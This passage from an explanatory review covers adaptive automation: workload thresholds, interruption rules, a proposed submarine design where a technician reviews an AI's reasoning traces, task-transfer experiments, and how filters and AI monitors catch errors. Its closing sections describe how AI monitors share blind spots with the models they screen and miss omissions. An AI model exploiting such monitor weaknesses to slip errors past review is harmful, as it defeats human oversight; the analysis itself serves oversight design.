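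Counting disagreements could lower the catch rate. The hybrid treats growing disagreement with the software as a sign that the operator is falling behind. That may usually be right, but an operator who has noticed that the software is misidentifying ships will also disagree with it more often. Unless the other measurements outweighed the disagreements, the system would give more contacts to the software just as the operator was starting to catch its errors.

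### Thresholds and switching back and forth

The lower the threshold, the earlier and more often the system helps. An air traffic study, *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022), warns that designers who do not understand the effects of different thresholds risk choosing them arbitrarily. Designers also have to choose an averaging period, and they face the same tradeoff between steadiness and delay as the Toulouse designers.

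Averaging can't stop the system from repeatedly giving and withdrawing help. Help lowers workload, which removes the condition that triggered the help, so the system withdraws it. Workload then rises and triggers help again.

Suppose a controller's workload is 70 on a scale of 100 with the full screen and 50 with a filtered one. Every ten seconds, the software sets its index to the average of the old value and the current workload. After one minute, traffic eases and both workload figures fall by 15 points. The table compares a single threshold at 60 with a pair of thresholds that turn the filter on above 60 and off below 40. All the numbers are invented.

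| Seconds | Index, one threshold | Filter | Index, two thresholds | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | off | 56 | off |
| 10 | 63 | on | 63 | on |
| 20 | 57 | off | 57 | on |
| 30 | 63 | on | 53 | on |
| 40 | 57 | off | 52 | on |
| 50 | 63 | on | 51 | on |
| 60 | 57 | off | 50 | on |
| 70 | 56 | off | 43 | on |
| 80 | 55 | off | 39 | off |
| 90 | 55 | off | 47 | off |

With one threshold, the screen changes six times in the first minute even though the traffic stays the same. Averaging over a longer period would slow the switching but not stop it. With two thresholds, the screen changes once when the load is high and once after it has dropped. Engineers call this hysteresis, and many thermostats use it to avoid turning a boiler on and off every few seconds.

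The gap between the thresholds should be at least as large as the relief that the help provides, which is 20 points here:

upper threshold − lower threshold ≥ relief

If the lower threshold were 50, the filter would cut a controller's workload from 65 to 45, switch off, and let the workload climb back to 65. Too wide a gap also causes problems. If the lower threshold were 30, a controller whose unaided workload had fallen to 55 would stay at 35 with the filter and never get the full screen back, even though a workload of 55 would not have triggered the filter. Any aircraft the software had wrongly hidden would also stay hidden.

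Designers need to know how much the automation reduces an operator's workload, which varies from person to person and over a shift. In real systems, the level of automation may take a long time to settle. Lagu tracked it in a second experiment and found no strong evidence that it stabilized within 30 minutes.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

A workload threshold doesn't account for how important an alert is. An overloaded pilot should still hear about a fire, and an idle one may not need to hear about a software update. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) instead compares the expected cost of interrupting the user with the expected cost of delaying the alert, using email as its main example.

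For each message, the software estimates the probability pᵢ that it belongs to urgency class i, in which every minute of delay costs cᵢ. It also estimates how many minutes T will pass before the person looks at the message unprompted. Telling the person now saves

value of interrupting = T × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …)

The person's current activity is uncertain too, so the software estimates the probability qⱼ of each state of attention j, in which an interruption costs kⱼ:

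cost of interrupting = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …

The rule is to interrupt when the value exceeds the cost.

Suppose a control-room operator is working on something else when a message about a pump arrives. The software estimates a 10 percent chance that the message is urgent, in which case each minute of delay loses 6 points, and a 90 percent chance that it is routine, in which case each minute loses 0.1 points. The expected loss from delay is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.69 points a minute. If the operator would normally check the messages in ten minutes, interrupting now avoids an expected loss of 6.9 points. There is a 70 percent chance that the operator is doing delicate work, in which case an interruption loses 8 points, and a 30 percent chance that the operator is free, in which case it loses 1. The expected loss from interrupting is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 points, which is less than 6.9, so the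 system should interrupt.

If the operator were going to check in five minutes anyway, the interruption would save only 3.45 points, so the message should wait. The system can also combine messages. Two messages worth 3.45 points each do not justify separate interruptions, but they justify a single alert if reading both loses the operator less than 6.9 points.

The rule makes the tradeoff explicit, but someone has to decide how much lost concentration matters, and the software estimates the probabilities. If it wrongly gave the pump message a 2 percent chance of being urgent, the value of interrupting would fall to about 2.2 points. The operator would hear nothing and, until they next checked the messages, could not tell that anything was wrong with the pump.

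Horvitz had applied similar reasoning at NASA Mission Control several years earlier. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe Vista, a system for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. Those engineers faced cluttered screens and sometimes had to decide quickly whether to stop a burn. Stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean, and continuing with a faulty engine could destroy it. One version of Vista went into service in 1993 and varied the amount of detail on the screen according to the likely faults. For the next version, Horvitz and Barry worked out how to value each extra piece of data. The software calculates which action an expert would choose with and without the data, and how much better the decision would be, so data that would not change the decision have no value. It then subtracts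 a penalty for the time needed to read the data.

That is sensible if the software's model of the engine is right, but a wrong model may assign a value of zero to the readings that would reveal the mistake, because those readings change nothing within the model. Horvitz and Barry planned to make the software account for gaps in its own models. They also let engineers call up any data by hand, and in a prototype they used the calculation to highlight important readings instead of removing the others.

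### Learning the rule from data

The email system learned to estimate urgency from about 1,500 messages that people had sorted into high and low priority. It used features such as the sender, the number of recipients, and phrases like "as soon as possible." One of the researchers then rated 200 new messages by hand, and the software's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with those ratings. This was a good result, but the ratings all came from one person who had helped build the system.

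A system can also learn how disruptive an interruption is likely to be. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a later system by Horvitz and others that used calendar entries and sensed activity to predict how disruptive taking a phone call would be. It also cites a study by Rosenthal and others in which some people did not mind interruptions at work and others found them very disruptive. A rule learned from one group may therefore work badly for another.

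A newer method learns a model of the operator and then computes a rule from it. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, applied it to a driver-support system. Their software repeatedly queried a simulated driver and condensed the responses into a small set of states and transitions. It then treated driving as a game between the automation and the human, and searched for a strategy that would avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modeled driver did. If no such strategy exists, designers must either give the automation more powers or describe the driver in more detail.

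This is a stronger guarantee than a good average score, but it covers only behavior in the model. The model came from a simulated driver, and a real driver may do something the simulated one never did. Hajnorouzi and colleagues included a step for correcting the model when it fails, but had not yet used it in their case study.

### A submarine design with two estimates

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a rule for an operator who has to review an AI system's reasoning while doing other dangerous work. The operator is a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. In the proposed design, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system investigates suspicious activity and produces a reasoning trace, a step-by-step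 justification of its conclusion, for the technician to check.

The traces arrive faster than anyone can read them. Most existing systems would send the technician the riskiest cases, as judged by the AI's confidence, and would send just as many during an attack as on a quiet night. To take account of the technician's capacity, Conklin and colleagues estimate it from data the submarine already records. This avoids electrodes and eye trackers, which need consent, cleaning and recalibration whenever the watch changes.

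The design first estimates load. The table gives its main rules.

| Data | High load | Medium load | Low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Periscope depth, or traveling on the surface | Surfaced for communications, or at the dock | Deep |
| Nearby contacts | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all beyond about 3 nautical miles |
| Maneuvers | 3 or more in the past hour | | |
| Emergencies and weapons | Torpedo in the water, man overboard, weapon powered, torpedo tube open | | |
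| Training | | | Training displays or simulated data in use |

A higher load means a smaller budget for reviewing traces. These rules estimate the load on the control room, not on the particular technician. Like other critical-event triggers, they don't account for the technician's own condition, so an exhausted sailor on a deep, quiet submarine would count as having plenty of capacity. Some rules also conflict. For example, twenty distant contacts meet the conditions for both high and low load. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds need calibration.

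The second estimate is exposure, the likelihood that activity on the submarine's outside connections will produce a real cyberattack, which rises when communications are active. Separately, the design scores the risk of each trace from signs such as the AI's confidence and the length of its reasoning. It also checks whether the submarine can reach experts on shore at that moment.

The system then assigns each trace one of four depths of review. At the shallowest, the AI handles the case alone and logs it. At the second, the technician checks only the riskiest step in the reasoning. At the third, the technician audits the whole chain. At the deepest, the system sends the case to a cyber team on shore, if the submarine can communicate. As the technician's capacity falls, the system raises the threshold for sending the technician a case and shows only the riskiest step in more of the cases it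 does send.

The system must keep the technician's load separate from the network's exposure to attack, because the two can require opposite changes to the threshold for showing a trace. During a routine communications window, the technician has time and the network is open to attack, so the threshold should fall. During torpedo evasion with no outside connection, the technician has no time and an attack from outside is unlikely, so the threshold for minor cases should rise. If a designer scored load and exposure from 0 to 10 and averaged them, the communications window (load 0, exposure 10) and the torpedo evasion (load 10, exposure 0) would both average 5, and the system would treat them alike.

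A rule based on load alone would be worse still. It would quiet the display when the crew is busy near the surface in a crowded passage, which is also when an intrusion would do great damage. In the proposed design, high load raises the threshold only for low-value traces, while high exposure lowers it. When both are high, the response depends on how important the alert is and whether help from shore is available. The design also leaves some signals, including the volume of non-cyber alerts, out of the load estimate, because an attacker who could inflate them might make the technician appear overloaded and so keep a real warning off the screen.

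However, exposure and load are not completely separate. Conklin and colleagues state that active communications should raise exposure without changing load, but elsewhere they list the state of the communication paths among the inputs to the capacity estimate. An implementation that followed that list could let communications affect both estimates.

Nobody has tested this architecture. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that data about the submarine's surroundings predict how well a person reviews traces, a hypothesis that could be false. They also recognize that letting the AI handle more cases when the workload is high could teach the technician to approve its work without thinking, so they require an audit log and regular forced reviews.

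### Who may change the automation

The submarine design changes the depth of review automatically. An adaptable version would leave that choice to the technician, but overloaded people may be bad at making it. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, prefer adaptive systems because adaptable ones rely on people to judge their own mental state accurately. De Greef and Arciszewski add that an operator with too much to do would probably neglect the extra task of asking for help.

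In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) tested the two approaches on students. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and watched four gauges. An automatic system normally corrected the gauges, and the students had to press a key when it failed. Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic control.

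In the first experiment, the NASA engagement index triggered the switches. In the second, different students pressed the space bar to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. Each experiment had a comparison group whose members received someone else's schedule of switches. Each experiment had 40 participants, and the researchers analyzed data from 36 of them.

In the second experiment, controlling the automation added to students' workload. Students who chose their own switches rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, while those who received the same schedules without choosing them rated it at 60.5. The students who chose also made larger errors in the fuel task. Students with the brain-based system rated their workload at 58.6, about 20 percent lower than those who chose their own switches.

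The effect on performance is less clear. The brain-based and self-controlled groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. The brain-based group caught 87 percent of the gauge failures and the self-controlled group caught 89 percent, so the lower workload did not bring a higher catch rate. The reliability of the gauge automation mattered more. In the second experiment, students caught 91 percent of failures when the automation failed to correct 35 percent of the deviations, but 80 percent when it failed to correct 10 percent.

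Manual control may also have done worse partly because of how the experiment offered it. Bailey and colleagues based the ten-second period on the average in the brain-based experiment, and they acknowledge that a longer period, or one the students could set, might have worked better. Most students used the automation only about 7 percent of the time. Those who used it more did worse on the joystick task, perhaps because switching distracted them or because people who were already struggling asked for more help. The brain-based and self-controlled groups were also in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparisons within each experiment.

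Clamann tested a middle course with 40 people, in which the computer suggested each change in automation and the person decided whether to accept it. In another session, the computer imposed the changes on the same people. During the automated periods, they performed the air traffic task significantly better when the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected that having to answer would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis and decisions, but found no evidence of this. The advantage may be partly due to timing, because suggested automation came on only when the person agreed to it.

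Together, the two studies favor systems that watch for the right moment to step in but let operators refuse, since workload detectors make many errors. Neither study tested whether operators keep reading suggestions after the first few hundred.

Aegis avoids repeated requests by having the ship's commander choose the rules for the current situation before combat. The rule base is deliberately small so that the people who set it can understand its consequences. The crew can then know in advance what the machine will do, without having to answer a request in the middle of a fight. But the commander has to foresee the situations in which the rules will apply, and Parasuraman and colleagues warn that even a small set of rules may interact in unintended ways.

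## Moving tasks between the operator and the machine

When a trigger fires, the system can change what the operator sees or take over part of the operator's work. Taking over a task relieves the operator more directly, but the operator then has to supervise the task and usually has to resume it later.

### How a transfer works

The system first has to choose which task to move. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025 by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a simulator that gives a pilot four tasks at once. The pilot puts out warning lights, changes radio settings on request, holds a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keeps two fuel tanks near a set level. The designers worked out in advance how heavily each of the 192 possible combinations of task demands would load a person. During a session, the software looks up the load for the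 current combination and the one due five seconds later, without measuring anything about the pilot. If the load crosses an upper limit, it picks the task whose removal should reduce the load most, and if the load drops below a lower limit, it picks one to give back.

The pilot then has to know which tasks the software is doing. In one version of the simulator, a task's switch turns red to suggest handing the task over and green to suggest taking it back. In another version, the software transfers the task without the pilot's approval. Either way, the pilot has reason to check the automated task, because the designers limited the automation to a score of about 80 percent on most tasks.

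The handback is harder for the pilot. To resume the fuel task, the pilot has to see how full each tank is and which pumps are running. The pilot also has to work out why, since a pump may have failed while the software was handling the task, and estimate when a tank will drift too far from its target. These are the three parts of situation awareness. Someone who had been doing the task all along would know most of this. The pilot must also fit the task in among the others. A handback therefore adds a burst of work just after the software has rated the load as low.

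### An experiment with uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a one-way transfer of a task. Sixteen young adults ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with one drone and one robot ground vehicle. As the drone flew, 20 possible targets appeared, and participants had six seconds to inspect each one and mark it as enemy or unknown. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, at places of interest or obstacles, and waited for instructions. Participants also had to answer the radio when they heard their call sign and respond to questions, such as whether enemy troops were in a certain sector.

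The remaining task was to watch a map. Eight times per mission, the icon of a target that the participant had already identified jumped two squares, and the participant had to press the space bar on noticing it. In a preliminary experiment, people noticed only 13 percent of the icon changes that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing. They noticed 42 percent of the other changes when the drone found 10 targets, but 28 percent when it found 20. Identifying targets evidently took attention away from the map, so target identification was a sensible task to automate.

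The main experiment had three conditions. In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the fixed condition, software took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. A spoken and written message announced the aid, which stayed on until the end of the mission. Participants flew four missions in each condition, two with an easy radio task and two with a hard one.

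| | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the whole mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly beat manual work. Participants in the adaptive condition also noticed more map changes (p < 0.02) and had a lower workload (p < 0.001) than those in the fixed condition. The difference on the questions was not significant, but that measure was coarse because only two questions came up in the second half of each mission. Participants noticed 57.8 percent of the last four map changes (about 2.3) in the adaptive condition and 42.9 percent (about 1.7) in the fixed one. That is a relative advantage of about 35 percent, although the paper at one point gives it as 54 percent.

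Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the software withheld the aid in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same aid, at the same point and for the same length of time, as in the fixed condition. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers left out the participants who had gone without the aid. The design therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people did better because the help was well timed or because they got less of it. The extra 15 percentage points may be due to chance, or to some unreported difference in how the researchers presented the two conditions.

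Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the aid brought the 13 participants who needed it in one set of missions up to the level of the three who did not. The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat without the aid. The test had only four map changes, and people who do badly on such a short test tend to do better the next time, while those who do well tend to do worse.

The tracking experiment by Prinzel and colleagues provides stronger evidence for the value of timing because it had a comparison group that followed schedules taken from other participants, although its task was much simpler.

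### Which part of the work to hand over

Designers can also automate part of a task, or automate it for part of the time. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both. Participants worked on a control task while monitoring a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level took over the control task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the session. At a low level, the machine mostly carries out what the person has decided, and at a high level it also makes most of the decisions. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

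The level of automation mattered most for the main control task, which people performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness but did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time that the control task was automated mattered most for watching the gauge. The larger the share, the better people watched it, presumably because they had more attention to spare. The two benefits did not add up, because low-level automation did not give the best performance when the control task was automated for the largest share of time. A designer therefore has to choose the level and the share together.

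The gauge result is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor several things at once. But the gauge was separate from the control task, so it didn't measure whether people used any of their spare attention to check the automation.

*Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) describes a smaller experiment that compared four kinds of automated help. Eight people directed simulated air traffic and watched a gauge. Neglecting the gauge counted as a sign of overload, so the software switched on one of the four aids when they neglected it and switched the aid off when they did better.

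| Kind of help | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | Showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination for two seconds as a rotating line passed over it |
| Analyzing information | Listed all aircraft in a table and marked those in conflict |
| Making decisions | Also recommended how to resolve each conflict |
| Carrying out actions | Took over all aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the center of the screen |

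While the aids were on, participants landed fewer aircraft with the table than with any of the other three aids. They knew the basic facts about the traffic best with the rotating line, which kept their eyes on the radar screen. Surprisingly, they had more conflicts with the decision aid, which recommended solutions to conflicts, than with the table. Perry and colleagues suggest that people may have waited for the aid to report a conflict before thinking about how to direct the aircraft. If so, they were relying on the aid instead of looking for conflicts themselves, which they would need to do if it ever missed one. The study had only eight participants, so the ranking of the four aids is uncertain.

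### Taking the task back

The same experiment provides some evidence about handing tasks back to the operator, because the aids switched off whenever the gauge readings improved. In the manual periods, participants landed more aircraft if they had just lost the rotating line or the table than if they had just lost the decision aid or the automatic tower. Perry and colleagues think people may have needed time to switch from the way of thinking that suited the decision aid back to the one they used when finding conflicts themselves.

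The time spent in each mode may be a simpler explanation. The researchers suggest that participants landed many aircraft with the decision aid partly because it stayed on for longer. In a 30-minute session, that would also leave less time to land aircraft manually. Participants also watched the gauge better in manual periods that followed the decision aid than in those that followed the rotating line or the automatic tower. If they had been struggling to rebuild their picture of the traffic, they should have watched the gauge worse.

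A planned handback comes with a signal, but often automation fails to deal with something and the operator has to notice. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied this with 204 university students, who had to prevent conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the two would come too close. For the others, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

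Students with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds faster. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, or about a third of the five-mile minimum separation. But these students did not catch a significantly larger share of the missed conflicts (p = 0.14). They also raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to intervene. It may also have helped that they had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout.

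The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point a student's workload rose above that student's own average, the odds of catching a conflict the machine had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue the factor was 1.4. This complicates adaptive automation, because a workload trigger would hand more tasks to the machine when people are worst at catching what it misses. The extra automation might relieve them enough to make up for this, but Griffiths and colleagues can't tell, since each student had the same degree of automation throughout. They also failed to reproduce several results of their earlier experiment, including its finding that people responded more slowly after their trust had risen. This time, students caught more of the missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average.

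### Asking the pilot, and explaining the change

The US Army study tested whether transfers go better if the pilot has to agree to them, and if the software shows the reasons for them. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions in the simulator. The software suggested transfers in two sessions and imposed them in the other two. In one session of each kind, a panel also showed pilots the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a transfer.

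The researchers froze the simulator at random moments and asked what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. The table gives some of the averages.

| | No panel, imposed | No panel, suggested | Panel, imposed | Panel, suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
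| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Pilots understood the situation considerably better when the software asked first, partly because of how the researchers measured understanding. Among other things, the researchers asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which would be easier to remember for pilots who had flipped the switches themselves. These pilots were slightly worse at perceiving the current state, but their radio scores were much higher, and answering the suggestions did not raise the workload they reported. The results favor asking first, as did those of Clamann's air traffic experiment.

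The findings about explanations are much harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened pilots' ability to predict what would come next, and they recommend leaving it off by default in demanding flight. But in their own data, average multitasking efficiency and prediction were better with the panel on, and self-rated workload hardly changed. They base the workload conclusion on composite scores that combine ten measures. The technique used to build these scores does not determine which end of the scale means "more workload," so the researchers may have read it backwards. This study is therefore not a good reason to remove explanations.

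The software also can't always ask the crew first. The researchers would impose transfers only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision, and would have the software justify the change and give the crew a quick way to take back control.

### How large the effects are

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The last column converts g to a more familiar form, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

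| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Share of people without adaptive automation whom the average person with it outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Better safety | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |

By the usual conventions, these effects are small to medium. Their order is plausible, since designers built most of these systems to reduce workload, and reducing workload does not always improve performance. But the exact figures deserve little confidence.

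The comparison groups included fixed automation and fully manual work. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, for example, operators noticed 22.6 percent of map changes when working manually and 42.9 percent with fixed automation. Including manual groups in the comparison therefore attributes much of that gain to adaptation. Johnson also included systems in which the operator does the switching, known as adaptable automation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adaptive automation.

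Readers also cannot check the calculation, because the paper does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied. It says each study's risk of bias would be assessed but gives no ratings. All three confidence intervals are exactly the same width, which would be unlikely if each outcome drew on a different set of studies. The reference list gives the wrong title and journal for Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper, and several of its links contain a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT.

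Another problem with the safety figure is that it combines quite different measures. Laboratory studies seldom have accidents to count, so Johnson used substitutes, such as tests of situation awareness and responses to failures. Automation could help operators answer more questions about the traffic without helping them notice that the automation has missed a conflict, and an average of the two measures would still improve.

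Better studies would probably also need to be larger and longer. The experiments on adaptive transfers described here had between 8 and 30 participants and sessions of 5 to 30 minutes. Such sessions are too short for anyone to lose a skill or get used to a machine that is nearly always right. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

### Errors after the handover

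Most of these experiments also provide no data on whether operators catch the automation's errors. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the researchers told participants to monitor the target recognition software, but did not report any software errors or how well participants monitored it. They analyzed target identification only for the first half of each mission, before the software came on. A participant who accepted every identification without looking could have had more time for the map and so scored better.

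The gauges in the other experiments are similarly limited because they show whether a person has attention to spare but were not part of the task the machine took over. Griffiths and colleagues did count how many of the automation's failures people caught, but in their experiment the task never switched between the person and the automation during a session.

The US Army study came close to combining the two, with adaptive transfers and automation designed to make mistakes. For instance, the automation sometimes entered the wrong radio channel, and the pilot then heard static. The researchers did not report how many of these mistakes pilots noticed, but they did record where pilots looked. Pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had agreed to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust. It could equally be complacency, since the automation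 was far from perfect and pilots who watched it less had less chance of seeing it fail.

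## How filtering changes the chance that an error is caught

A filter hides some of the machine's errors from the operator but leaves the operator more attention for the rest. A short calculation shows when filtering raises the chance that an error is caught.

### Errors shown and errors noticed

Suppose a machine produces a batch of items, some of them wrong, and a filter shows the operator only part of the batch. The operator catches an error if the filter shows it and the operator then notices it. If r is the share of the errors that the filter shows, and d₁ is the share of those that the operator notices, then

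catch rate = r × d₁

Without a filter, the operator sees every error and notices a share d₀. The filter therefore helps only if

r × d₁ > d₀, or r > d₀ / d₁

In the table, which uses invented numbers, a machine produces 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. An operator who checks all 1,000 notices 15 percent of the errors. Given a list of only 100 items, the same operator notices 60 percent of the errors on it.

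| | No filter | Good filter | Poor filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items shown | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of errors shown (r) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Errors shown | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Share of those noticed | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Errors caught, on average | 3 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Errors hidden | 0 | 2 | 16 |

The filter breaks even when it shows the operator 25 percent of the errors (r = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25). That standard is easy to meet only because the unaided operator was noticing just 15 percent of them. If the operator had been noticing 45 percent, the filter would have to show 75 percent to avoid doing harm. Filters are therefore most useful where human review has already broken down, and they become more dangerous the better that review was working.

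Shortening the list doesn't help by itself, because a filter that picked 100 of the 1,000 items at random would show 10 percent of the errors, well below break-even. The first attention an item gets may also help the most. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of this with a language model rather than a person as the reviewer. The model checked drafts against company accounts, seeing one line of the accounts per lookup. It caught 32 percent of the planted defects with one lookup per draft, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

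Suppose this reviewer has nine drafts and nine lookups. One lookup per draft catches 32 percent of the defects. Using all nine on a single draft catches everything in it, but a randomly chosen draft contains on average only 11 percent of the defects. A filter would have to pick a draft with almost three times the average number of defects to catch as many as one lookup per draft does. People may not follow the same curve, but if they do, a quick look at every draft is harder to improve on than it seems.

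### Filters that stop errors themselves

Some filters also block items without asking anyone, as an email filter does with obvious spam. If b is the share of errors that the filter blocks, then the share that the filter and the operator stop between them is

share stopped = b + r × d₁

The remaining errors, a share of 1 − b − r, go through without anyone seeing them. Suppose the poor filter in the table still shows the operator 4 errors but also blocks 10 of the other 16. The filter and operator then stop 12.4 errors on average, compared with 3 without the filter. The system is much safer, even though the operator's own catch rate has fallen from 15 to 12 percent. That lower rate still matters because if an update breaks the blocking, only 12 percent of errors will be caught.

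Blocking also creates errors. If the filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of the 980 correct items, about 20 disappear, and the operator is no more likely to notice them than to notice the hidden errors. The filter will probably also block the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, so the operator may notice fewer than 60 percent of the errors that remain.

### Shared blind spots

A filter's overall accuracy doesn't determine r. A filter may recognize 90 percent of errors in general and still miss most of the errors that one particular machine makes, if both tend to fail on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ be the share of false claims that the machine wrongly accepts, p₂ the share that the filter wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between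 their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the filter shows the operator whatever it disagrees with, then

r = 1 − shared errors / p₁

Suppose the machine wrongly accepts 5 percent of false claims and the filter wrongly accepts 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5 percent, so r, the share of the machine's errors that the filter catches, is 0.90. With the same error rates but a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 2.9 percent, and r drops to 0.43. At 0.69, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, the filter accepts every false claim the machine accepts, and r is zero.

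The 0.36 is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family. They tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. On average, the second model disagreed with only 39 to 43 percent of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the type of probe. A filter that showed only disagreements would therefore have had an r of about 0.4.

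Using a filter from a different model family helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, the correlation fell to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, that share was slightly higher for models from different families than for models from the same family. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a company would learn far more by testing the pair itself than by checking who made the two models.

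An AI filter may make the same errors as the system it screens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A better filter makes fewer errors, but it may share a larger proportion of them with the system it screens.

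Shared inputs are a separate problem that training cannot solve. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated an AI system that looks for mistakes in applications for SNAP, the US food assistance program, before the state pays. If an applicant never mentions a job, nothing in the file reveals it, so the caseworker and the AI both miss it. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with payment error rates of at least 6 percent, the level at which a new federal law makes states share the cost of benefits. Checking only the cases the AI flagged brought 19 of them below that level. When staff also searched the unflagged cases, riskiest first, 26 fell below it. These figures depend on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has built. Under different assumptions about which kinds of error the AI could detect, checking only flagged cases brought between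 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent.

Language models also have trouble noticing that something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models compared AI-written notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. The models were good at spotting added or altered facts. But when the researchers deleted a fact from the note, the best of eight simple designs with a tolerable false-alarm rate flagged 8.3 percent of the incomplete notes and 6.5 percent of the complete ones.

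A doctor who read only the flagged notes would catch at most 8.3 percent of the omissions, even if they noticed every one in those notes. In an experiment by Biro and others that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, though the comparison is rough because the task was different. Fox and colleagues got much better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9 percent of the incomplete notes, with 6.2 percent false alarms. The doctor would still have to notice roughly 70 to 90 percent of the flagged omissions to do as well as Biro's physicians.

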